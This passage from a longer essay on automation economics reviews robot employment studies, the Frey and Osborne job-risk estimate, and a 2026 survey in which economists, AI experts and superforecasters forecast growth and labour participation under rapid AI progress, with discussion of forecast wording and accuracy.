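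A regional study includes jobs lost at local competitors and shops, so it can show losses where a study of firms that use robots shows gains. However, it misses benefits that reach every region equally, such as cheaper cars. To estimate a national total from either kind of study, economists need a model of how firms and regions affect one another, and the estimate depends partly on that model.

**Uneven effects within firms.** In *Robots and Workers*, Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025) linked Dutch customs data on robot imports to individual workers' tax records for 2009 to 2020. Firms that adopted robots produced about 15% more and employed about 4% more people than similar firms. Wages fell by 5.4% for blue-collar workers in routine jobs but rose by 3.4% for everyone else.

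When the researchers followed the same people over time, the effects shrank to a 1% fall and a 1.5% rise. Part of the original gap existed because firms that later bought robots already employed people with higher earning potential in the jobs robots did not do. The researchers also sorted workers by education and by an index of how easily robots could replace their occupation, and again found that vulnerable workers lost and others gained.

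The study counts a firm as a robot user once it has imported robots worth about €2,500 in total. The average therefore includes firms that automated very little, and the effects at heavily automated plants could be larger.

These studies cover only a few of the physical occupations that a robot production loop would have to replace. In the American data, job losses are concentrated in assembly and other routine manual work. In Germany, industries outside manufacturing, including mining and construction, used far fewer robots, so there is little evidence yet of what happens when robots can dig ore or build factories.

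### The forecast that 47% of jobs were at risk

In *The Future of Employment*, Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, meaning that they were in occupations that computers, including those that control robots, might become able to take over. The figure became famous, often as a prediction of mass unemployment, but the paper did not estimate how many jobs would actually be lost.

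Frey and Osborne started at a seminar with machine-learning researchers, who labelled by hand the 70 occupations they felt most sure about as automatable or not. Frey and Osborne then took nine scores for each occupation from O*NET, a US government database of the skills that jobs require, covering abilities that machines lacked at the time, such as dexterity, originality and persuasion. A statistical program learned how the scores related to the labels, then estimated the probability that each of 702 occupations was automatable. Probabilities above 70% counted as high risk, according to American Action Forum's *Understanding job loss predictions from artificial intelligence*. About 47% of American workers had jobs in that group.

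The program had no examples of occupations that machines had already taken over. It could only extend the experts' opinions about 70 jobs to the rest, along with any mistakes in them. ITIF's *Oops The Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022) criticizes it for rating fashion models, school bus drivers and barbers as high-risk.

The timing was also vague. Slides from the research project Technequality quote Frey and Osborne's horizon as "perhaps a decade or two", so the end of the longer period is still seven years away. Acemoglu and Restrepo raise the deeper problem that such estimates don't account for how other industries and occupations respond. A bank that automates its branches may open more of them, or its customers may spend the money this saves them on something that employs other people.

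Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations by automation risk proved more useful than their estimate of the total share of jobs at high risk. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* covered a decade in 21 countries. Employment grew by 6% in high-risk jobs and by 18% in low-risk ones, and total employment rose in every country. If American jobs had grown at those rates, the high-risk share would have fallen only from Frey and Osborne's 47% to about 44%.

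ITIF found an even weaker pattern, with higher-scoring occupations only slightly more likely to lose jobs. *AI Hasn't Been So Bad for Jobs* describes a study by Michael Handel of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, who picked 11 occupations often considered threatened and found that many gained workers between 2008 and 2018.

Broady, at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compared American employment in 2019 and 2024. Occupations that Frey and Osborne rated as at high or moderate risk of automation again did worse than those they rated as low risk. But occupations in which people could use AI for many tasks gained jobs and pay overall.

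### AI and young workers in 2026

An occupation can grow even as it becomes harder to enter. In August 2026, the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers overall.

French data are similar in one respect. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in the total number of employees. Employers seem to be hiring fewer beginners and keeping the staff they have, much as German factories did when they bought robots.

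Statistics Canada, however, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Young Canadians also found fewer openings in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that a general slowdown in hiring was at least partly responsible. A general slowdown is a weaker explanation for the American gap, which is between young people in exposed jobs and their peers. But many AI-exposed occupations are in software and business services, where hiring could have slowed for other reasons. The results from the three countries are compatible with an early effect of AI on beginners but do not establish it.

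### Are workers like horses?

Wassily Leontief, who developed the input-output tables behind Binder's growth estimates, expected that "labor will become less and less important" as machines improved. He compared human workers to farm horses, which were essential until tractors arrived. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in the early twentieth century but only about 3 million by 1960.

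The number of horses grew roughly sixfold between 1840 and 1900, as railways spread. Trains carried goods between towns, but horses still had to haul them to and from the stations, so more trains meant more work for horses. An economist in 1900 who compared places with many steam engines to places with few might have concluded that engines were good for horses. Engines stopped being good for horses once lorries and tractors could do the remaining jobs.

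The studies of industrial robots could mislead in the same way. People built the robots studied and did the tasks those robots could not do. The French firms hired more workers because their expanding production still needed people, and the new German jobs were in services that robots did not provide. A closed robot production loop would remove the need for people in this work. According to Acemoglu and Restrepo, about two-thirds of the cost of an American robot goes to local specialists who install, program and maintain it. In a closed loop, other robots would do that work too.

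The American losses can't simply be scaled up either. At 3.3 jobs per robot, about 50 million robots would replace all of the roughly 160 million workers in the United States. That would be around 300 robots per thousand workers, whereas Acemoglu and Restrepo studied the effect of adding one. So many robots would also change prices, wages and the kinds of work people do, which could make each robot's effect much smaller or much larger.

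The comparison with horses shows how quickly a worker's value can fall when the last useful tasks disappear, but it describes less well what would happen to the people. Horses could do only a few kinds of work, while a person who loses a factory job can learn another trade, as long as there are trades that robots have not mastered. The number of horses also fell because their owners stopped breeding animals they had no use for, a decision nobody makes about human workers.

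Unlike horses, people also own property, vote and buy things. Shares in robot companies, taxes on the robots' owners and demand for human services could therefore support people even if machines did most work more cheaply.

Most of these advantages protect people's incomes rather than the market value of their work, so Leontief's comparison could hold for human labour but not for living standards.

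## What economists, AI experts and superforecasters predict

Few economists expect machines to replace human workers as they replaced horses, even if robots become able to do every job in a factory. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public to predict the state of the American economy in 2030 and 2050. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete.

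Each person gave an overall forecast and separate forecasts for three scenarios: slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. The rapid scenario includes robots close to those a robot production loop would need, so the forecasts for it show how these groups think such robots would affect growth and work.

### The world they had to imagine

In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best human minds and workers. It can do years of research in days, weeks or months, and no freelance programmer can outdo it. A robot can enter an unfamiliar home anywhere in the world and make a hot drink, wash the dishes and fix the plumbing, all faster and more reliably than most people. In advanced factories, robots can do every task unaided, including those that demand the most dexterity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter summary with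 the same title, says the robots can "perform all tasks in autonomous factories".

The scenario describes what systems can do, and under the survey's instructions, regulation, social norms or slow integration could still keep them out of use. A capability counts as achieved if even one system has it. The system must be as reliable as a human professional, and its computing must cost no more than the professional's pay, but the test excludes the price of the robot. The scenario also doesn't mention mines, building sites or power stations. A forecaster could therefore expect the scenario to happen and still think that self-reinforcing robot production would need a lot of human work.

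On average, economists gave the rapid progress scenario a 14% chance of best matching the world at the end of 2030. They gave 47% to moderate progress, in which factory robots can switch between tasks without much reprogramming, and 39% to slow progress, in which factory robots do repetitive, precise jobs. The table shows each group's average probability of rapid progress and its median forecasts for growth and the labour force participation rate, which was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

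| Group | Chance of rapid progress | Annual growth 2045–49, overall | Annual growth 2045–49 if progress is rapid (80% range) | Participation 2050, overall | Participation 2050 if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% | 3.5% (1–7%) | 58.3% | 55% |
| AI experts | 16% | 3% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) | 60% | 54% |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% | 4% (1–7%) | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 18% | 2.8% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1%) | 60% | 57.7% |

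The groups' forecasts are surprisingly close. AI experts are only slightly more confident of rapid progress than superforecasters, and none of the median forecasts comes near explosive growth, whether that means 15% or 30% a year.

The medians hide large differences between individuals. A quarter of the AI experts expected growth of 10% or more in the rapid world. A quarter of the superforecasters put their best guess for participation there at about 36% or less, which would mean that nearly two-thirds of adults neither had a job nor were looking for one. When asked for the level that participation had only a 10% chance of falling below, a quarter of them answered 15% or less. The typical superforecaster agrees with the typical economist, but a sizeable minority of superforecasters takes seriously the possibility that most human work will end.

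Karger and colleagues also pooled each group's forecasts into one probability distribution. In the rapid world, economists give about a 5% chance to growth above 10% a year in 2045–49, superforecasters about 6% and AI experts about 10%. Across all worlds, economists and superforecasters give it a chance of around 1% or less. These small probabilities are rough, because the researchers fitted a bell curve to three numbers from each person, and a bell curve gives little probability to extreme outcomes.

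### What would be left for people to do

Economists expect US labour force participation to fall to 59.2% by 2050 even if AI progress is slow, partly because the population is ageing. They expect rapid progress to lower it by another 4.2 percentage points. With about 270 million American adults today, that is roughly 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round down to 10 million.

In the rapid world, the median economist expects the share of the labour force in mining, construction and manufacturing to fall from about 13% to 8% by 2050. If the adult population stayed at today's level and 55% of adults were in the labour force, 8% would be about 12 million people, down from 21.6 million in January 2024. Roughly half of these jobs would therefore remain twenty years after robots become able to do all the work in an advanced factory. Care and service work, a broad group that includes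 shops and transport, would grow from 46% of the labour force to 57%.

The forecasts for income are less gloomy than those for jobs. In the rapid scenario, economists expect workers' share of national income to fall from 55% to 45% by 2050, but the economy to more than double. Together, these forecasts imply that total pay would be about 90% higher than today, and higher than in the economists' overall forecast. They expect median household income to reach $100,000 after inflation, up from about $81,000 in 2023. They also expect the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth, a level the United States last reached in 1939.

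Economists' policy preferences are consistent with these forecasts. About 72% support paying for displaced workers to retrain, which they think would raise labor force participation in 2030 by one percentage point if progress is rapid. Only 14% support guaranteeing everyone a government job, compared with 57% of the public. Retraining makes sense if people can move to work that robots don't do, so this support suggests that most economists expect such work to exist. Several economists added that machines might improve faster than people could retrain.

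### Doubling in twenty years or in one

The largest disagreement about self-reinforcing robot production is over how fast the economy would grow. An economy that grows by 3.5% a year doubles in twenty years. Binder calculates from production data that the economy would double in about one year once robots can do all the work and industry has the right mix of factories.

The survey's design may account for some of it. Respondents forecast average growth for 2025–29 and 2045–49, but not for the years between. If robots could do every job from the beginning of 2030, and the robot sector grew at 0.6 a year, then in the simple transition model described earlier total output would first double in about 4.5 years, and the next seven doublings would take another nine years. By late 2043 output would be 256 times as high, close to the limit that sunlight might set. An industrial explosion could therefore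 begin and end between the two periods, and someone who expected one could still predict modest growth for 2045–49.

At least one economist reasoned partly along these lines, expecting growth to be highest while firms were adopting the new technology and much lower in 2045–49 if adoption had peaked a few years earlier. Others thought AI would reach the same level by 2050 in all three scenarios, so the scenario for 2030 would hardly affect their later forecasts.

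Timing can't explain most of the gap, though. The participation rate is a level, not a growth rate, so it would still show the effects of an explosion that had ended. If robots had multiplied 256-fold and could do nearly any job, it would be odd for 55% of adults to be working or looking for work, unless most of them had jobs that customers or laws reserved for people. The median economist evidently doesn't expect the explosion before 2050.

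### The economists' reasons

Economists most often explained their modest forecasts by pointing to slow and uneven adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades after their invention to raise productivity. One economist wrote that the typical manufacturer took 50 years to switch to electric power, and expected AI to spread faster but still slowly. The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes a similar argument from experience with robots and self-driving cars. He thinks that making something work at scale is far harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers, and that people wrongly assume supply chains and customer support will develop without effort.

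This is a strong argument about existing firms, which have to redesign their work around a new machine. It is weaker against self-reinforcing robot production, which could start small and grow beside the old economy without existing factories changing their methods. Slow adoption would hold back that growth only if it also affected the new sector, for example because robots kept breaking down in unforeseen ways. Brooks's examples suggest that such breakdowns would happen, at least for the first several years.

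Some economists argued that energy, chips and construction times limit growth. "Power plants and robots need to be built first," one of them wrote. That is a good reason to expect little change by 2030, when the robots become capable in the scenario, but a poor reason to expect little change in 2045–49, because many power plants can be built in fifteen years. The argument that some tasks will stay human would apply for longer, but it appears less often than these bottlenecks among the reasons the Forecasting Research Institute lists.

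**Population and politics.** An ageing population and lower immigration reduce the number of workers, and economists also mentioned trade wars, climate change and political instability. Fewer workers would matter much less if robots did the work, so anyone who applies this reason to the rapid world must think production will still depend on people. War and instability could slow any economy, including an automated one.

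A number of economists doubted that a developed country could sustain growth above 10%, since none has ever done so. Past growth rates are a sensible starting point for most forecasts, but they all come from economies that needed human workers and couldn't manufacture more labour. The rapid scenario assumes that the need for human workers becomes much smaller.

A few raised points about what gross domestic product (GDP) measures. One economist thought growth needs customers as well as factories, and demand would be weak if most of the gains went to a few people. The economist also pointed out that AI might make some services so cheap that their recorded value falls. Robots could therefore produce far more without GDP rising in proportion.

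Even the optimists wrote little about robots that build robots. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 tended to expect scientific breakthroughs instead, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. A superforecaster who predicted growth of about 10% in 2045–49 attributed it to cheap automation, quantum computers and nuclear fusion. An economist who thought growth could reach at most about 20% expected consumption, natural resources and politics to limit it. These answers suggest that many respondents had other factors in mind, rather than that they had considered robots building robots and rejected the idea.

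Some of the highest and lowest forecasts come from the same people. The economist who gave 20% growth as an optimistic figure for 2050 called it "material utopia for all" but also saw at least a 10% risk of catastrophe. A superforecaster who expected AI to boost growth massively put the chance of human extinction at 40% if anyone builds artificial general intelligence. Both gave −100% as their pessimistic figure, so averaging such answers would produce a growth rate that neither expects.

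### Do they disagree about AI or about the economy?

The economist Tom Cunningham has argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing the total variance in the forecasts, a measure of how widely they spread, into parts. If Y is growth and S is the scenario, then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S]).

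The first term is the average spread within a scenario. The second is the spread between the averages for different scenarios. Each can be divided again, into one person's uncertainty and disagreement between people. For economists' forecasts of growth up to 2030, the results are:

| Source of variance | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% |
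| Disagreement about what happens within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will occur | 0.3% |

Economists' disagreement about the effects of AI is about fifty times as large as their disagreement about its progress. In their forecasts of labor force participation in 2050, disagreement about what would happen in a given scenario accounts for 40% of the variance, and disagreement about which scenario will occur accounts for only 0.2%. The remaining 60% or so comes from the economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts.

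Uncertainty about the pace of AI progress accounts for little of the variance in economists' growth forecasts because most economists expect even rapid progress to have modest effects. They expect growth to be about one percentage point higher in the rapid scenario than in the others. With a 14% chance of that scenario, the variance between scenarios is about 0.14 × 0.86 × 1², or 0.12, which is roughly 5% of the total of 2.23. If they had expected growth of 30% in the rapid scenario, the same calculation would give a figure near 90, and almost all of the variance would come from not knowing which scenario will occur.

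This finding challenges Binder's view that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen. Economists still predicted 3.5% growth when asked to assume robots that could do every task in an advanced factory. Binder could reply that they didn't fully accept the assumption. According to Karger and colleagues, respondents who departed from the scenario usually imagined faster progress in AI's mental abilities and slower progress in robotics. If many economists did this, their forecasts are about an intelligence explosion without an industrial one.

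The survey's design may also have pulled the answers towards past trends. The forecasting page prominently displayed historical data, and Karger and colleagues suggest that people may have relied on it too much. Of 4,866 experts invited, 147 finished the survey, and the economists among them were younger and more often European than the economists invited. Weighting the answers to correct for this made little difference. But weighting can't correct for differences in opinion, so the sample would still be skewed if economists who find the subject silly were less likely to spend eight hours on it.

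### Other panels and platforms

In February 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute also runs, asked its members a shorter version of the same questions. The median probability of rapid progress was 20% among its 54 economists and 15% among its 55 superforecasters, compared with 10% for both groups in the main survey. The panel answered later on average and contains different people, so it is hard to say how much of the difference reflects a change in opinion.

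Its 51 computer scientists expect larger effects on work than economists do. In the rapid world, their median forecast was growth of 5.5% in 2045–49 and participation of 50% in 2050, and a quarter of them expected participation of 30% or less. They know the most about the technology but have no special knowledge of how labour markets respond, and even their median growth forecast is far below Binder's.

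The panel returned to long-term questions between April 20th and May 11th, 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. If that happened, they expected the agreement in about 2050, with a one-in-four chance of 2039 or earlier. Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance and, on the same condition, expected it in about 2047. The definition of artificial general intelligence covers only non-physical work and allows the AI to cost up to five times as much as a person, so these forecasts could come true before self-reinforcing robot production is possible.

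Panel members also forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Experts gave a 35% chance to "technology of the century", the level of electricity, and another 35% to the two levels above it, which include agriculture and the rise of humans. Superforecasters gave 34% and about 32%, respectively. Over nine months, the average superforecaster's expected level had risen by 0.39 and the average expert's by 0.20, which narrowed the gap between the groups because superforecasters had started lower.

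They had been much more sceptical in 2022. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the same institute organised, superforecasters gave about a 3% chance that world economic growth would exceed 15% in any year before 2100. Experts gave a higher chance, and the two groups disagreed more about AI than about anything else. Superforecasters also gave about a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare by 2030 that artificial general intelligence existed. That question differs from one about rapid progress by 2030, but the difference in wording alone cannot explain an increase from about 1% to 13%.

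Prediction platforms ask narrower questions about robots. In July 2026, 112 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 74% probability that a commercially available, general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video would cost under $20,000 before 2030. Commenters pointed out that many robots, including humanoids, were already cheaper than that. A price under $20,000 would be low enough for self-reinforcing production, since Binder's main estimate uses $30,000, but a robot that can learn tasks from video may still be too slow or unreliable to earn back its price.

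Metaculus' *What will the percent change in people employed as laborers and movers* is a better test because it asks about jobs rather than products. Only 35 people had answered it. They argue, much as the economists do, that humanoids aren't ready for mass use and that unions may slow their adoption, but that firms could lease robots instead of buying them. Such a forecast also depends on how many robots factories could build by 2030, which Denain and Rivière estimate. Even if the robots were capable, their number would limit how many movers they could replace.

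### How wording changes the answers

The same group of experts can give very different answers to questions that seem to mean the same thing. In a survey by Grace and colleagues (2024), 2,778 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about machines being able to carry out every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2116.

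AI researchers' forecasts for full automation were 2047 when the question was about tasks and 2116 when it was about occupations. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do all tasks could do all occupations too. Neither question asked about adoption. The 69-year gap probably arises because the two words bring different things to mind. "Tasks" suggests a list of separate problems, while "occupations" suggests nurses, judges and plumbers, with all the small things they do that nobody writes down. Quoting only one of the dates as the researchers' forecast for full automation leaves out half of the evidence.

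The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel shows a similar pattern. In February 2026, its median expert gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance by the end of 2030. In spring, the experts' answers about artificial general intelligence implied a 20% chance by 2039 (a quarter of 80%), even though the rapid scenario sounds more demanding because it includes skilled robots. A likely explanation is that the rapid scenario only has to be the best match among three, while the definition of artificial general intelligence has to be met in full. Someone who expects an outcome halfway between the moderate and rapid scenarios might reasonably give the rapid one a good chance without expecting robots that can fix plumbing anywhere in the world.

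That also changes the meaning of the economists' 14%, which is their estimate of the chance that a future panel of experts would choose "rapid" more often than "moderate" or "slow". Respondents had to divide 100% among these three scenarios even if they expected less progress than in the slow one, where AI can do half of all one-day freelance programming jobs and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes.

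An earlier version of the question caused more confusion. In June 2025, panel members estimated what share of a future panel would choose each scenario, and experts' average answer for the rapid one was 22.3%. Someone certain that 22% of the panel would choose "rapid" and 48% "moderate" would answer 22%, but would give "rapid" no chance of being the most popular choice. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its launch report after readers objected that it had presented such shares as probabilities. Karger and colleagues used the clearer wording but also showed respondents the older result, which may have influenced the answers.

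### Forecasts from arguments and scenarios

Karger and colleagues mention two of the most quoted forecasts, which are far apart and each based on the forecasters' own arguments. The economist Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, because most of the tasks it affects are either of low value or hard to automate reliably. Erdil and Besiroglu gave explosive growth roughly even odds by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour.

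Both estimates could be right, since Acemoglu's is about AI that helps with some office tasks and Erdil and Besiroglu's is about AI that can do nearly everything. But their 50% is hard to reconcile with the superforecasters' 3% from 2022. Both figures can hold only if the chance of building AI that can broadly replace workers before 2100 is at most about 6%. Few people on the 2026 panel would accept a figure that low, even if they think the physical part will take longer.

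*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming in early 2027 and then AI research, and by the end of the year it surpasses people at almost everything. It then directs the rapid construction of robots and factories. The writers considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were later. In December 2025 they published a new model that put the full automation of programming about three years later than their previous model had.

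A scenario like this helps show how one step might lead to the next, and why robots might come soon after very capable AI rather than decades later. Its detail also makes it more persuasive than it should be. If a scenario has five steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole scenario has only a 33% chance of happening. Moving an early date by three years also moves every later date, so the robot factories are the least certain part of the timetable.

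### How far forecasting skill reaches

Superforecasters have earned some trust. Most of those in the survey were among the most accurate 2% in a year of a large tournament run by an American intelligence research agency, and the others did very well on a public forecasting site. They stayed accurate for several years on questions about world politics, so luck is not a good explanation. Those questions were resolved soon enough for the forecasters to be scored and to learn from their mistakes, but nobody has had such feedback on twenty-five-year forecasts of an automated economy.

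Part of superforecasters' skill is starting with how often something has happened before. Past growth was the main reason they gave for their GDP forecasts, and it was not among the top reasons for any other group. This habit protects them from hype, and it would have led them to rightly doubt most predictions of technological unemployment in the past two centuries. It also leads them to give a low probability to anything that has never happened, even if there is a good argument for it. The low probabilities they give explosive growth therefore add less to the economists' argument from history than they seem to, because both rest largely on the same record of past growth.

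Their forecasts about AI have been less accurate. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance and experts an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

Experts and superforecasters were too cautious again in the spring survey. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete at least 80% of the time, based on how long a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports that both groups expected it to reach about 3.5 hours by the end of 2026. Eighteen days after the survey opened, METR published a result of just over three hours for a new model.

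The forecasts erred in the same direction, by underestimating progress. A forecaster who expects to keep raising an estimate should raise it now, so the repeated upward revisions are a reason to think that the 13–16% for rapid progress by 2030 was too low when people gave it, at least for software. The revisions are a weaker reason to raise forecasts of economic growth. People who underestimated AI at mathematics may still be right that economies change slowly, and most of the disagreement between economists is about how quickly economies change. Good results in programming also do not guarantee progress in robotics, where respondents already tended to expect less.

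Summaries of these panels can make the forecasts look firmer than they are. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment, a company that recruits superforecasters from its public site, objects to how the Forecasting Research Institute presented results in February 2026 on when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting. Good Judgment says the blog post left out nuance from the full report. The company has an interest in the question, since it argues that the best forecasts come from superforecasters working with AI. But the same complaint applies to the 3.5% growth that economists expect in the rapid world. That figure is the middle of a range from 1% to 7%, and it is based on a scenario that many of the economists may have altered in their heads.

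The forecasts for 2030 will be the first that can be properly tested. Economists expect labor force participation of about 59% at the beginning of that year if progress is rapid, compared with 61% in their overall forecast. A recession could easily hide that difference. Asking forecasters what would change their minds might produce useful answers sooner. In a pilot survey about the acceleration of AI research, METR (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters what they would predict under several hypothetical conditions. Researchers could similarly ask what forecasters would expect for growth and jobs if the human hours needed to build a robot, counted across the whole supply chain, halved in two years.
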